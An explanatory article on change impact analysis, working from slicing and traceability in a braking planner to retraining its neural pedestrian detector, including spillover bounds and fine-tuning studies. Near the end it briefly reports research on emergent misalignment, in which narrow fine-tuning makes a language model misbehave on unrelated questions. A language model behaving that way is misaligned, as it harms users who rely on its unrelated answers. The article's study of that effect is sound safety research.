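# Change impact analysis when requirements change for a trained neural network

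## What does change impact analysis do for hand-written code?

Change impact analysis identifies what a proposed change to a system will affect, and what engineers must therefore modify or check again. It comes from the maintenance of large programs, where a small edit in one place can break something far away. Jönsson and Lindvall, in the textbook chapter *Impact Analysis*, recall that some of the most expensive programming errors known in 1983 each came from changing a single digit in a correct program. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, requires makers of safety-critical systems to determine which software modules a modification affects and which earlier safety activities they must repeat.

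In *Impact Analysis* (1993), Arnold and Bohner found no agreed definition of the term. Their later definition, which Jönsson and Lindvall quote, has become the usual one. It covers identifying the possible consequences of a change, including unintended ones, and "estimating what needs to be modified" before anyone makes the change. A manager needs the estimate to work out what the change will cost, and a safety engineer needs the list of consequences to decide what to recheck.

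A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or component must do, and under which conditions. Traceability means recorded links between requirements, design, code or data, tests and safety evidence. The impact set is the collection of items that a change affects. Arnold and Bohner distinguish the set that engineers first suspect, the larger set that the analysis estimates, and the actual set that the finished change touched. The estimated set should contain all of the actual set and as little else as possible. A regression is behavior that was acceptable before a change but not after it, and regression testing means running tests after a change to look for regressions. Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, call it necessary but expensive.

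Engineers find the impact set in three ways. They follow trace links from a requirement to its design, code and tests. They follow dependencies inside the source code, such as function calls and data flow between variables, which tools can extract automatically. Or they rely on expert judgment, often by asking a colleague who knows the system. In a study that Jönsson and Lindvall cite, asking a colleague was the most common method among developers, and reading the source code was the second most common. About half of the developers also consulted design models, but they doubted that the models were up to date.

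### A changed requirement in a braking system

In an invented example, a car's automatic emergency braking system has two software parts. The pedestrian detector, a trained neural network, takes a camera image and reports the position and class of each road user in it: pedestrian, cyclist or e-scooter rider. The planner, which programmers wrote by hand, uses that report to decide whether to brake. Researchers have built real systems like this, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

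So far the manufacturer has treated e-scooter riders as pedestrians. It now requires the system to treat them as cyclists, who move faster and call for earlier braking. A table in the planner gives each class a motion profile, the range of speeds and turns that the planner must allow for. The new requirement changes the entry for e-scooter riders from "walking" to "cycling".

An engineer uses the traceability matrix to find out what else the edit affects. This table marks which modules implement each requirement, and its last column lists the tests for each requirement. A module is a part of the code that has a stated interface and that engineers can change or replace without reading the rest.

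| Requirement | Road-user table | Path prediction | Brake decision | Camera check | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Give each class of road user its stated motion profile | × | | | | T1, T2, T3, T4 |
| R2. Predict the region that a road user with a given profile can reach | | × | | | T5, T6, T7 |
| R3. Brake when that region overlaps the car's path | | | × | | T8, T9 |
| R4. Release the brake when the driver overrides it | | | × | | T10 |
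| R5. Report a blocked camera within 50 milliseconds | | | | × | T11, T12 |

The changed sentence belongs to R1, whose row has one mark, under the road-user table, and lists four tests. T1 checks that a pedestrian gets the walking profile, T2 that a cyclist gets the cycling profile, and T3 which profile an e-scooter rider gets. T4 runs the whole planner on a scene in which an e-scooter rider crosses the road. The engineer edits the table entry, writes new expected results for T3 and T4, and runs all four tests. T1 and T2 serve as regression tests, so their results must not change. The engineer skips the other eight tests because each runs one module alone, on inputs that the test supplies.

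Real projects follow much the same routine with more documentation. The *Impact Analysis Template* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, instructs users to find the affected work products through existing links between requirements, architecture and implementation. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, studied a maker of industrial control systems whose developers answer twelve questions before committing a code change. The questions cover the modified modules and their safety levels, the documents to revise and the tests to run. The completed forms become part of the safety case, which also needs checking after a change. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) describes how developers traditionally do this by hand, reviewing whether each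 piece of evidence still supports its claim.

### Why engineers can trust the short list

Interfaces help show which parts of a system a change can affect. Path prediction accepts a position and a profile and returns a region. It never reads the road-user table, so its own tests cannot depend on the table's contents. Yazdanshenas and Moonen's *Fine-Grained Change Impact Analysis for Component-Based Product Families* applies this idea to shutdown and fire-detection systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg Maritime, where a typical installation connects about 5,000 component instances. Their tool works out once, for each component, which inputs can influence which outputs. It can then trace a change's effects across the installation without analyzing the inside of every component again.

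The source code also allows a direct check on the matrix. Program slicing is a method for computing which statements can influence a chosen value. Horwitz, Reps and Binkley, in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, define a slice as all statements that might affect the value of a variable at a given point in the program. Here is the planner in four lines:

```
1  profile = table[user.class]
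2  region  = predict(user.position, profile)
3  brake   = overlaps(region, car.path)
4  blocked = image.contrast < 50
```

The slice for `brake` at line 3 contains lines 1, 2 and 3, but not line 4. A slicing tool finds the slice by tracking two kinds of dependence. A statement has a data dependence on another when it uses a value that the other set and nothing has overwritten in between. It has a control dependence on another, such as an `if`, when the other determines whether it runs. The tool builds a graph of these dependences and collects every statement connected by a path to the chosen value.

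For impact analysis, engineers follow the same graph forwards from the edit. Gallagher and Binkley, in *Program Slicing*, call the result a forward slice and use it to separate the tests that a change may affect from those it cannot. The forward slice from the table contains lines 1, 2 and 3. The new profile therefore influences the braking decision, even though the matrix marks only the table, so the list must include T4, the test of the whole planner. The camera check lies outside the slice. A test that never executes an edited statement runs the same instructions on the same data as before, so its result cannot change. Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, prove that a selection method based on this principle is safe under certain conditions.

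The argument holds for every input, including untested ones. Weiser (1984) showed in *Program Slicing* that no algorithm can always find the smallest possible slice, because such an algorithm would also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts. Practical tools therefore compute conservative slices, which may contain unnecessary statements but leave out none that matter. In the example, a tool that treats the whole table as one variable cannot tell its entries apart, so it flags the tests for pedestrians and cyclists along with those for e-scooter riders, which adds only a few minutes of testing.

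An engineer can also tell from the source code which situations the change affects. The planner looks up the new entry only when the detector reports an e-scooter rider, so it makes the same decisions as before in every other scene.

### Where this already fails in ordinary software

These guarantees cover only the dependencies that the analysis takes into account, and some are easy to miss. When two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, use the same variable, the order in which they run can change the result. Gallagher and Binkley give a short program in which one statement may read 11, 21 or 121 from a shared variable, depending on a branch and on which thread gets there first. A slicer has to track additional kinds of dependence to cover such cases. Code from outside suppliers is also hard to analyze when its source is unavailable. Weiser's method then has to assume that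 a routine reads and changes every external variable, which makes the slice larger.

A change can affect code through timing even where no data flows. Suppose the cycling profile makes path prediction search a larger region and take a few milliseconds longer. The camera check runs next on the same processor, so it finishes late and misses its 50-millisecond limit. No variable connects the road-user table to the camera check, so the slice and the matrix both leave the check out. Developers of embedded software rarely record time-sensitive dependencies, which can then cause hidden side effects, according to earlier research cited in *Change Impact Analysis at the Interface of System and Embedded Software Design* (Kilpinen, Clarkson and Eckert, 2006).

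Sometimes the links are missing. Kilpinen and colleagues spent seven weeks with the group at Rolls-Royce that designs control systems for aircraft engines. The group had a traceability tool that could perform impact analysis, but its links were often incomplete or out of date, so the designers judged the effects of a change from experience instead. In the company's records, almost a third of all errors in the system requirements were knock-on effects of changes whose impact somebody had misjudged. This evidence comes from one company, but Jönsson and Lindvall also cite an industrial project whose staff underestimated the amount of change by a factor of three.

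Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 engineers who worked on a system of more than a million lines of code. None named tracing a change through the source code as a major difficulty. They struggled to identify which requirements a change affected, which documents to update and which tests to run, especially tests only indirectly connected to the change. The part of the job that slicing can automate therefore seems to be the one engineers already manage fairly well, and the rest depends on people keeping records.

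A complete analysis may also return too much to be useful. Gallagher and Binkley report that an average backward slice contains about a third of the program. In 30 of 45 programs that researchers examined, at least a fifth of the code formed a single cluster in which every statement depended on every other, and in one program the cluster held 94% of the code. An edit inside such a cluster can affect all of it, so the analysis can't return a short list of code to test. The result is still correct, and the engineer at least learns that nearly everything needs testing.

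### The network in the same system

The new requirement also affects the pedestrian detector. Under the old rule, the detector could mistake an e-scooter rider for a pedestrian without affecting braking, since the planner gave both the walking profile. Now the same mistake makes the car brake too late. The manufacturer has to make the detector better at telling the two apart, and the detector has no table entry to edit.

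A neural network turns the numbers in an image into numbers for positions and classes through a long chain of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. The multipliers are called weights, and a detector of this sort may have millions of them. Programmers write the code for the operations, but training sets the weights. The training program runs the network on an image that people have labelled with the right answer, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a large dataset. If the requirement changes, the manufacturer can retrain the network, which means learning the weights again from a revised dataset. It can also fine-tune the network, which means continuing from the existing weights on a smaller dataset, here perhaps a few thousand pictures of e-scooter riders.

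Write the detector as a function f(x; θ), where x is a camera image, θ stands for all the weights together, and the value of f is the list of road users that the planner receives. Fine-tuning leaves the code for f alone and replaces θ with new weights θ′. For the planner, the impact set contained modules and tests. For the network, the useful impact set consists of inputs, namely the images on which the two versions give different answers:

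I = { x : f(x; θ′) ≠ f(x; θ) }

Some of these images are target inputs, the ones the manufacturer had in mind, which show people on e-scooters. All other images are off-target inputs. A change in behavior on them is called spillover, and the absence of spillover is called locality. If the old detector reported a pedestrian with an umbrella at dusk and the fine-tuned one no longer does, that image belongs to the impact set, and the spillover on it is also a regression.

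No source text lists the members of this impact set. In the planner, a condition in the code confines the change to scenes with a reported e-scooter rider. The detector's weights contain no such condition for an engineer to read, because every image passes through largely the same numbers. A slicer applied to the program that runs the detector would correctly show that every reported road user depends on the whole weight file, but this doesn't narrow the set. Engineers also can't try every input, because a small color image of 640 by 480 pixels has about 10 to the power of 2.2 million possible versions, although only a tiny share of them look like a street. They can run both detectors on the images they have and note where the answers differ. This gives them a sample of the impact set, and the size and choice of the image collection determine how much of the set the sample contains.

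## How far can a changed requirement be traced into a trained network?

Comparing two detectors on stored images shows part of the impact set, but only once the new detector exists. To plan the change, the manufacturer has to work from its records. For a network, these are the requirements, the training data specification, the labelled images, the training settings, the weights, the test results and the safety argument. An engineer can trace the e-scooter change from one record to the next as far as the weights, but the links stop there and start again only at the test results.

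### The records on either side of the weights

Borg and colleagues published such records for SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built for a driving simulator. The top-level system requirement is that the car must brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The team derived numeric limits for the detector from this requirement. For example, the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 meters and raise at most one false alarm per thousand images within 80 meters. In the e-scooter case, the manufacturer might also limit the detector to reporting at most 2% of riders within 50 meters as pedestrians. Engineers can list the effects of the change at this link between the system requirement and the detector's limits, but they must do part of the work by hand. Requirements tools such as IBM DOORS and Jama Connect keep links within a single environment but do not automatically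 create links into models built with other tools, according to *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026).

The limits on the detector lead to requirements for its data. The SMIRK team recorded these links in a matrix of 12 detector requirements against 19 data requirements, much like the planner's matrix of requirements and modules. The limit on missed pedestrians is linked to only one data requirement, that the images include every type of pedestrian the car may meet. The general requirement to identify pedestrians is linked to 18 of the 19, so if it changes, the engineer has to revisit nearly the whole data specification. For e-scooters, the manufacturer would add a requirement that the images show riders at all relevant distances and angles.

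The engineer then has to trace the change from the data specification to individual images. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a requirement to recognize obstacles in towns applies equally to every image in an urban dataset, so linking every image to that requirement does not justify any particular one. They propose a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts and links each image to its part. With this model, the manufacturer could count its e-scooter images by type of street, see which types have none, and list the labels to recheck. Labels may need rechecking because annotators had little reason under the old rule to care whether a distant figure was walking or riding.

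Changes to the training settings are easy to trace, because two versions of a settings file can be compared line by line. The SMIRK team trained an unmodified public detector design, YOLOv5s, for ten passes over the data.

Training produces a file of about 7.5 million weights. Good records can show which images and settings produced it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) says records should also list everything derived from each item, so that engineers can trace a faulty input to every product it affected. After researchers at Stanford found images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of image links, their report recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. A complete list of everything derived from the dataset would include those models, but it would not show which of their outputs the images had influenced.

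According to Aravantinos and Diehl, the links cannot go further because the requirements for a neural network are not detailed enough. In ordinary development, engineers refine a requirement until a programmer can write the code from it without further information, as the aviation software standard DO-178C describes. Engineers use neural networks where nobody has managed that refinement. For example, no one can state in terms of pixel values what separates an e-scooter rider from a pedestrian, so there is no detailed requirement for a particular weight to implement. A training program could record which images influenced each weight most, but a reviewer would learn nothing from that record without knowing what the weight does. Aravantinos and Diehl considered that impossible to know in 2018. Researchers have since explained parts of some networks, but engineers still cannot find the weights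 that implement a changed requirement.

As a substitute, they suggest tracing the engineers' decisions. Each new version of the network is linked to the previous version and its score on one agreed metric, so that a reviewer can check whether each step was an improvement. They admit that a developer could hide failed attempts. They also assume a fixed dataset, but a changed requirement usually changes the dataset. An anonymous reviewer, whose report they printed with the paper, raised the more basic objection that a careful map from requirements to images gives no confidence that the trained network will meet the requirements.

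Only testing can supply that confidence, and test results can be linked to requirements. The SMIRK team measured the detector on nine slices of the test images, such as nearby pedestrians, running pedestrians and children, and tied most slices to a numbered requirement. After retraining, an engineer can rerun these measurements, compare them with the limits and see which requirements the network now fails to meet. However, the results are rates on a sample of images, and nobody expects a network to pass every test case.

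The links continue from the test results into the safety argument. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a scheme for camera-based perception in which a new version of the trained component directly affects only the claims that contain measured error rates. Engineers recompute those rates, the higher claims follow automatically, and the test datasets stay the same. This works when the task stays the same, because the task determines which claims the argument needs. The e-scooter requirement changes the task, so the manufacturer now needs a claim about how often the detector mistakes riders for pedestrians, and test images to support it. According to *Transfer Assurance*, current practice is more cautious and calls for a full reassessment after any retraining, because even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects.

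### Changes that can leave the weights alone

Some requirement changes don't require changing the weights, so the ordinary method still covers them. The table groups changes by what they require of a pedestrian detector and the code around it.

| Type of change | Example | Can engineers meet it without new weights? |
|---|---|---|
| New class of object | Report wheelchair users separately | Rarely. The network has no output for the class, though a second detector could run beside it |
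| Wider operating domain | Work at night as well as by day | Only if tests show that the existing network is already good enough at night |
| Stricter threshold | Halve the number of false alarms | Often, with a higher confidence threshold or a filter, but at the cost of more missed pedestrians |
| Behavior to remove | Stop reporting people on posters | Sometimes, if other code can recognize the case, for example from radar data |
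| Changed policy | Brake earlier for e-scooter riders | Yes, if the policy is in hand-written code such as the planner |

The e-scooter change belongs in two rows. It is a changed policy for the planner and a stricter accuracy limit for the detector.

A confidence threshold is the simplest of these measures, and the effects of changing it are known exactly. The detector gives every object it finds a score s between 0 and 1, and ordinary code discards objects whose score is below a threshold t. Raising the threshold to t′ removes the objects with t ≤ s < t′ and changes nothing else. This holds for every image, including untested ones, because the weights, and therefore the scores, stay the same. But changing the threshold only trades false alarms for missed objects or the reverse, so there may be no threshold that satisfies a new requirement for both fewer false alarms and fewer missed pedestrians.

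The SMIRK team set its threshold at 0.448, which met the limit on false alarms with some margin on 27,843 validation images. On other test images the detector raised 0.42 false alarms per hundred images, four times the limit. The team added a filter rather than retrain the detector. The filter is a small second network that compresses the part of the image around a detected object and tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the training data, so the system ignores the detection. False alarms fell to 0.012 per hundred images.

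As a side effect, the filter raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 meters from 0.18% to 3.2% on a separate set of verification images, which was still within the limit of 7%. Over all distances, misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for the man in these images but only from 74 to 87 for the woman. This is probably because he was a construction worker and the filter had learned from images of three people in casual or business clothes. Because a filter of this kind can only remove detections, engineers know the direction of every change in advance, but they have to run the filter to find out whom it affects.

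Engineers can also restrict where the system operates. SMIRK is meant only for rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. The manufacturer in the example could switch its system off in city centers, where most e-scooters are, until a better detector is ready. Or it could change the planner again and give the cycling profile to everyone the detector reports as a pedestrian. Confusing the two classes would then be harmless, as it was under the old rule, but the car would brake earlier for people on foot, sometimes unnecessarily. The SMIRK team considered unnecessary braking a potentially fatal hazard.

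If a network has only a few numeric inputs, engineers can check its output across a finite grid covering the input space. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method, intended for aviation, that runs the network on every point of such a grid, compares each output with a table of correct decisions, and stores a correction wherever the two differ. If the decision rule changed, engineers could repeat the process and store new corrections without changing the weights, and they would know the behavior at every grid point. Camera images have far too many possible values for this method.

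### Searching the records automatically

Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021) found in their literature review, *Safety Case Maintenance*, that safety standards give no specific guidance on updating a safety case after a change. Several researchers have tried to automate parts of this manual work for learned components.

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a partly automatic method that starts from a change in the input space, meaning the range of situations the component must handle. The method covers the part of the safety argument that claims the data are sufficient. It describes in words and numbers how the change affects other products of the safety process, such as datasets and performance requirements. It also recommends how to deal with each effect, but safety engineers still make the decisions.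 In the e-scooter case, the input would be the greater importance of riders among road users, and the output might include a warning that the training set has too few riders and advice to collect more data on them. The team implemented the method in FASTEN, a software environment for safety engineering, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving. The method identifies which data and requirements need attention before retraining, but it does not predict how the retrained detector will behave.

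Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, start instead from the evidence in the safety argument. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. It may be safe in one factory but not in another with narrower corridors or a different speed. The safety argument is a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. The team rewrites each piece of evidence and each assumption as a logical formula or a measurable quantity, adds descriptive tags and stores it in a database.

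One branch claims that a false alarm is a nuisance but not a danger, because whoever is following the vehicle can stop in time. With a condition about other sensors left out, the formula is:

gap(t) ≥ d, and a false alarm occurs at time t ⇒ gap(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T

Here gap is the distance to the follower, d is the follower's maximum braking distance and T is the longest time the vehicle needs to brake. The tags include "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". If a factory introduces heavier forklifts, which take longer to stop, an engineer can search for "braking distance". The tool highlights this evidence, and the engineer checks whether the forklifts will keep the longer distance that the formula now gives. The formula does not depend on the network's weights and covers a false alarm on any image, so retraining the detector cannot invalidate it. A measured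 miss rate elsewhere in the same argument would have to be measured again after retraining.

Cheng and colleagues then distinguish three situations. If all the evidence still holds, engineers only update the stored values, perhaps repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence fails, they try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the argument itself no longer fits, people have to rewrite it. The e-scooter change would need more data and probably a new branch in the argument, since the old argument had no reason to treat confusing riders with pedestrians as dangerous. The team built a working prototype, which can find only evidence that somebody has tagged correctly, but did not measure how much affected evidence it finds or misses.

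*Automated Change Impact Analysis for Deep Learning Programs* (Bhatia, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Wollongong, presents a method for analyzing the program that defines and trains a network. The method first sorts a code change into a category, such as a change to the network's layers, to a training setting or to a technique against overfitting. It then uses "co-change rules" to predict what else the developer should change. For example, a rule might be that developers who change the number of output classes usually change the error measure too. Some rules come from the literature, and the method extracts others from past code changes. It keeps an extracted rule only if its parts changed together often enough (its support) and if a change to one part was usually accompanied by a change to the other (its confidence).

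Bhatia tested the method on code changes from public projects that use Keras, a library for building neural networks. At the best settings for support and confidence, the combined rules found an average of 93.2% of the parts that were actually affected (their recall). A component based on a large language model found 65.6% and made many wrong suggestions. The method would help a programmer who adds a class to the detector. But if the manufacturer retrains the detector on new e-scooter images with the same program, every weight may change while the code stays the same, so the method has nothing to analyze.

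Language models do better at an earlier step, finding the other requirements that a changed requirement affects. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called ProReFiCIA on 11 changes to a satellite system with 192 requirements. The tool found 28 of the 33 affected requirements and raised 30 false alarms, so an engineer had to read only about 3% of the document for each change. Averaged over the changes, recall was 85.7%, and it rose to 95.8% when the model could also consult background documents. Asking about one requirement at a time found all 33 but produced 252 false alarms. *DRILS* (Etezadi, Darif and colleagues, 2026) reports an average recall of 87.1% on three automotive systems with a newer tool, which also uses a graph of the dependencies between requirements. Of the requirements it flagged, 76.3% were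 affected, compared with 41.3% for ProReFiCIA on the same systems. The test documents were small. ProReFiCIA used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may do better. These tools read requirement documents and do not examine the network. In the e-scooter case, they could point the manufacturer to a forgotten requirement about cyclists, but not to the images on which the retrained detector will behave differently.

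## Why can a small weight update change behavior on unrelated inputs?

Engineers can choose which images to fine-tune on, but the new weights apply to every image the detector receives. The detector's early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole image. A filter that responds to upright edges helps the network pick out legs, lamp posts and the steering columns of e-scooters. If training on e-scooter images changes the weights in that filter, its response to legs and lamp posts changes too.

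Many networks contain units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. When a unit is at zero for an image, slightly changing the weights that feed it doesn't affect the network's output for that image. But the units at zero vary from image to image, so almost every weight affects the output for some off-target inputs.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes the consequence for maintenance as the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if a model combines many input signals and is retrained after the values of one signal shift, the weights on all the others may change. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect. The paper extends the principle to training settings, sampling methods and the choice of data. The principle comes from Google engineers' experience with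 live systems, and it gives no way to work out how much the outputs will change or for which inputs.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (2026) that, under certain conditions, spillover to unrelated inputs can't fall below a calculable level. A model with two weights is enough to show why.

### A model with two weights

The model multiplies each of its two input numbers by a weight and adds the results, so f(x; θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Suppose a new requirement says that the output for the input (1, 1) must rise by 1. Any pair of weight changes that adds up to 1 works. The smallest is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, and gradient descent produces this change. The table compares it with (0, 1), which also meets the requirement but has length 1.

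| Input | Distance from (1, 1) | Output change after (0.5, 0.5) | Output change after (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The smallest weight change raises the output for (1, 0) by 0.5, although the new requirement didn't call for this, and leaves the output for (1, −1) unchanged. In general, it raises the output by half the sum of the two input numbers, so the impact set is every input whose two numbers don't sum to zero.

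Awasthi and colleagues measure spillover as an average over an evaluation distribution, a chosen population of inputs with a probability for each. The spillover loss is half the mean squared change in output:

Spill = ½ · E‖f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ)‖²

E is the average over the evaluation inputs x. If there are two equally likely inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both outputs change by 0.5, so the mean squared change is 0.25 and the spillover loss is 0.125.

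### The lower bound

The theorem extends this calculation to networks by using the gradient of the output, which lists how fast the output for a given input changes as each weight increases. In the two-weight model, the gradient equals the input, but in a network it also depends on the current weights.

The tangent space of the fine-tuning samples is the set of all weight changes formed by adding multiples of the gradients at those samples. With the single sample (1, 1), it consists of all changes that move both weights by the same amount. It matters because gradient descent builds its update from these same gradients.

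The overlap, γ, measures how strongly such changes affect the outputs on the evaluation inputs. If the network is treated as linear, γ² is the smallest mean squared change in output over the evaluation distribution that a weight change of length 1 in the tangent space can cause. The example has only one direction, (0.71, 0.71). A step of length 1 along it changes the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 0.71 each, so γ² is 0.5.

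The theorem then states, with the outputs left in their original scale:

Spill ≥ c · γ² · ‖r‖² / σ²

The size of the edit, ‖r‖, is how much the outputs on the fine-tuning samples must change. The most those outputs can change per unit of weight change is σ, and c is a constant that the paper does not calculate, though it can be ½ for a linear model. Doubling either the overlap or the size of the edit quadruples the bound. In the example, ‖r‖ is 1 and σ² is 2, so the bound is ½ × 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.125, which equals the spillover found above.

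To change the outputs on the samples by ‖r‖, the weights must move a distance of at least about ‖r‖/σ, because a unit of movement changes those outputs by at most σ. Gradient descent moves the weights by adding up gradients at the samples, so the movement stays almost entirely inside the tangent space. Every direction in that space changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ per unit of distance, in root mean square. Multiplying the distance by γ and squaring gives the bound, a mean squared change of at least about (γ‖r‖/σ)².

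A real network is not linear, so a linear analysis of the edit has two errors. The network's gradients shift as the weights move, so part of the update leaves the original tangent space, and its outputs do not follow a straight line even when the weights do. Awasthi and colleagues show that both errors shrink faster than the main term as the edit gets smaller, so the main term dominates when the edit is small enough. Earlier theorists had used the fact that weights move only a short distance in this regime, known as lazy training, to prove that training succeeds. For an engineer editing a network, the short distance is a disadvantage because it confines the update to directions that also affect other inputs.

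For the e-scooter change, the manufacturer should therefore check what else the update directions affect. If the weight changes that correct the output on e-scooter images also strongly affect the output on pedestrian images, then fitting the e-scooter images will change the results for pedestrians, even with very cautious training.

### Why small updates and distant inputs offer no protection

Engineers often try to limit side effects by keeping the weights close to their old values, for example by stopping training early or using a low learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. This can fail, as the table shows: if only the output for (1, 0) matters, the larger weight change is harmless and the smaller one is not. Adding more weights does not help either. In a linear model with a million inputs, all equal to 1 in the fine-tuning sample, raising the output by 1 takes a change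 of only a millionth in each weight, but the output for an input that is half 1s and half 0s still rises by 0.5.

Distance between inputs is no better for predicting which outputs will change. In the table, (1, −1) and (3, 1) are equally far from the target input, but the smallest update doesn't change the output for (1, −1) and raises the output for (3, 1) by 2.

Awasthi and colleagues tested both points on a linear model, a two-layer network and a small network with one attention layer, the component modern language models rely on. They trained each model on a mixture of two artificial populations of inputs, A and B. Then they changed the labels on a few inputs from A, fine-tuned each model on those inputs alone, and measured how much the outputs on B changed. They ran each condition 40 times.

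One set of experiments used populations A and B whose inputs each lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and varied how many of the six directions they shared. With 32 fine-tuning samples, the mean squared change on B rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. The change on B also tracked the overlap calculated from the models' gradients. When all six directions are shared, B is the same population as A, so a large change is expected, and the useful evidence is the steady rise between the two extremes.

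In a test of distance, A and B had the same average, but B's inputs were spread ever more widely, which moved them farther from the fine-tuning samples. Spillover grew. This shows that distant inputs aren't necessarily safe, but not that distance is irrelevant, because B's inputs also became larger, and a linear model reacts more strongly to larger inputs. The theorem predicts the increase for the linear model, since γ² grows in proportion to B's variance.

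In the attention model with 100 samples, adding a penalty that pulled the weights back towards their old values greatly reduced how far they moved, but the spillover remained large where A and B overlapped strongly.

In much larger models, too, updates that move the weights a comparable distance can have very different effects on a model's broader abilities, according to *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, on translation. They updated the bottom 16 layers in one version, and the bottom 4 and then the top 12 in another. The two versions differed from the original model's behavior by similar amounts, 0.10 and 0.13 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Yet the average score for translating out of four chosen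 languages fell from 47.1 to 37.1 in the first version and rose to 50.8 in the second. Scores on unrelated mathematics, coding and reasoning tests fell by 3.1 points in the first and 1.0 in the second. Both versions updated 16 layers, so the difference was in the direction of the update.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem assumes squared error as the training loss, but classifiers and language models usually use a different loss. It also assumes that the fine-tuning samples are few compared with the number of weights and that the update is small enough for a linear approximation to hold.

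The last assumption doesn't always hold in practice. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) proves, again for squared error, that a penalty on distance from the starting weights keeps a fine-tuned model close to its linear approximation. It also cites earlier experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning did not behave linearly. A penalty strong enough to guarantee linearity may stop the model from learning the new task well.

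The bound also weakens as engineers add samples, because γ² is the smallest value over all directions in the tangent space and each sample can add directions. In the two-weight model, suppose (1, 0) is the only evaluation input and engineers add a second fine-tuning sample, (1, −1), whose output should stay the same. The update and the spillover loss are still (0.5, 0.5) and 0.125. But the tangent space now includes the direction (0, 1), which has no effect on the evaluation input, so γ and the bound both drop to zero. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand e-scooter pictures would create thousands of directions, and a single harmless one is enough to make the bound useless.

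A low overlap score is therefore no evidence that an update is safe. To skip tests, an engineer needs an upper limit on what may have changed, like the one the forward slice gave for the planner, but this theorem gives only a lower limit. The theorem is also about an average, so it can't identify which images change. It counts both improvements and regressions on off-target inputs as spillover.

Awasthi and colleagues tested only small models on artificial data. They suggest that overlap may explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a language model misbehave on unrelated questions, but say that confirming this will take more detailed experiments on real language models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. In that study, narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal signals in similar directions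 on the training and evaluation prompts.

### Updates designed for low overlap

The theorem applies to plain gradient descent on the new samples, so it doesn't rule out methods that choose a different direction. In the two-weight model, the change (0, 1) meets the new requirement and leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. But if the manufacturer must protect both (1, 0) and (0, 1), no update works, because the target (1, 1) is the sum of these two inputs and the changes in their outputs must add up to 1. The same limit applies to any network as long as the linear approximation is good. If the gradient at the target is a linear combination of the gradients at protected inputs, at least one protected output has to change.

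In language models, gradients seem to help identify which inputs are connected. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compared the gradients of pairs of facts. The more closely the two gradients aligned, the better an edit to one fact carried over to the other, with a correlation of up to 0.85. This implies that an edit can also spread between logically unrelated facts if the model stores them in similar places. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the same comparison to estimate which facts tend to change together.

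Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, built a method for fine-tuning language models around this idea. They estimate off-target change with a formula much like the one behind the overlap:

drift ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

Here Δ is the weight change, and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's answers are to each direction of change on a reference set of prompts whose answers should stay the same. The method looks for the update that most improves the target task while keeping the drift within a limit. The solution is proportional to −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the target loss, I is the identity matrix and α depends on the limit. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the update in the directions to which the reference answers are most sensitive. In the two-weight model, with (1, 0) as the protected input and α = 0.1, this formula gives a change of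 about (0.08, 0.92) once scaled to meet the requirement. The spillover loss on (1, 0) falls from 0.125 to about 0.003.

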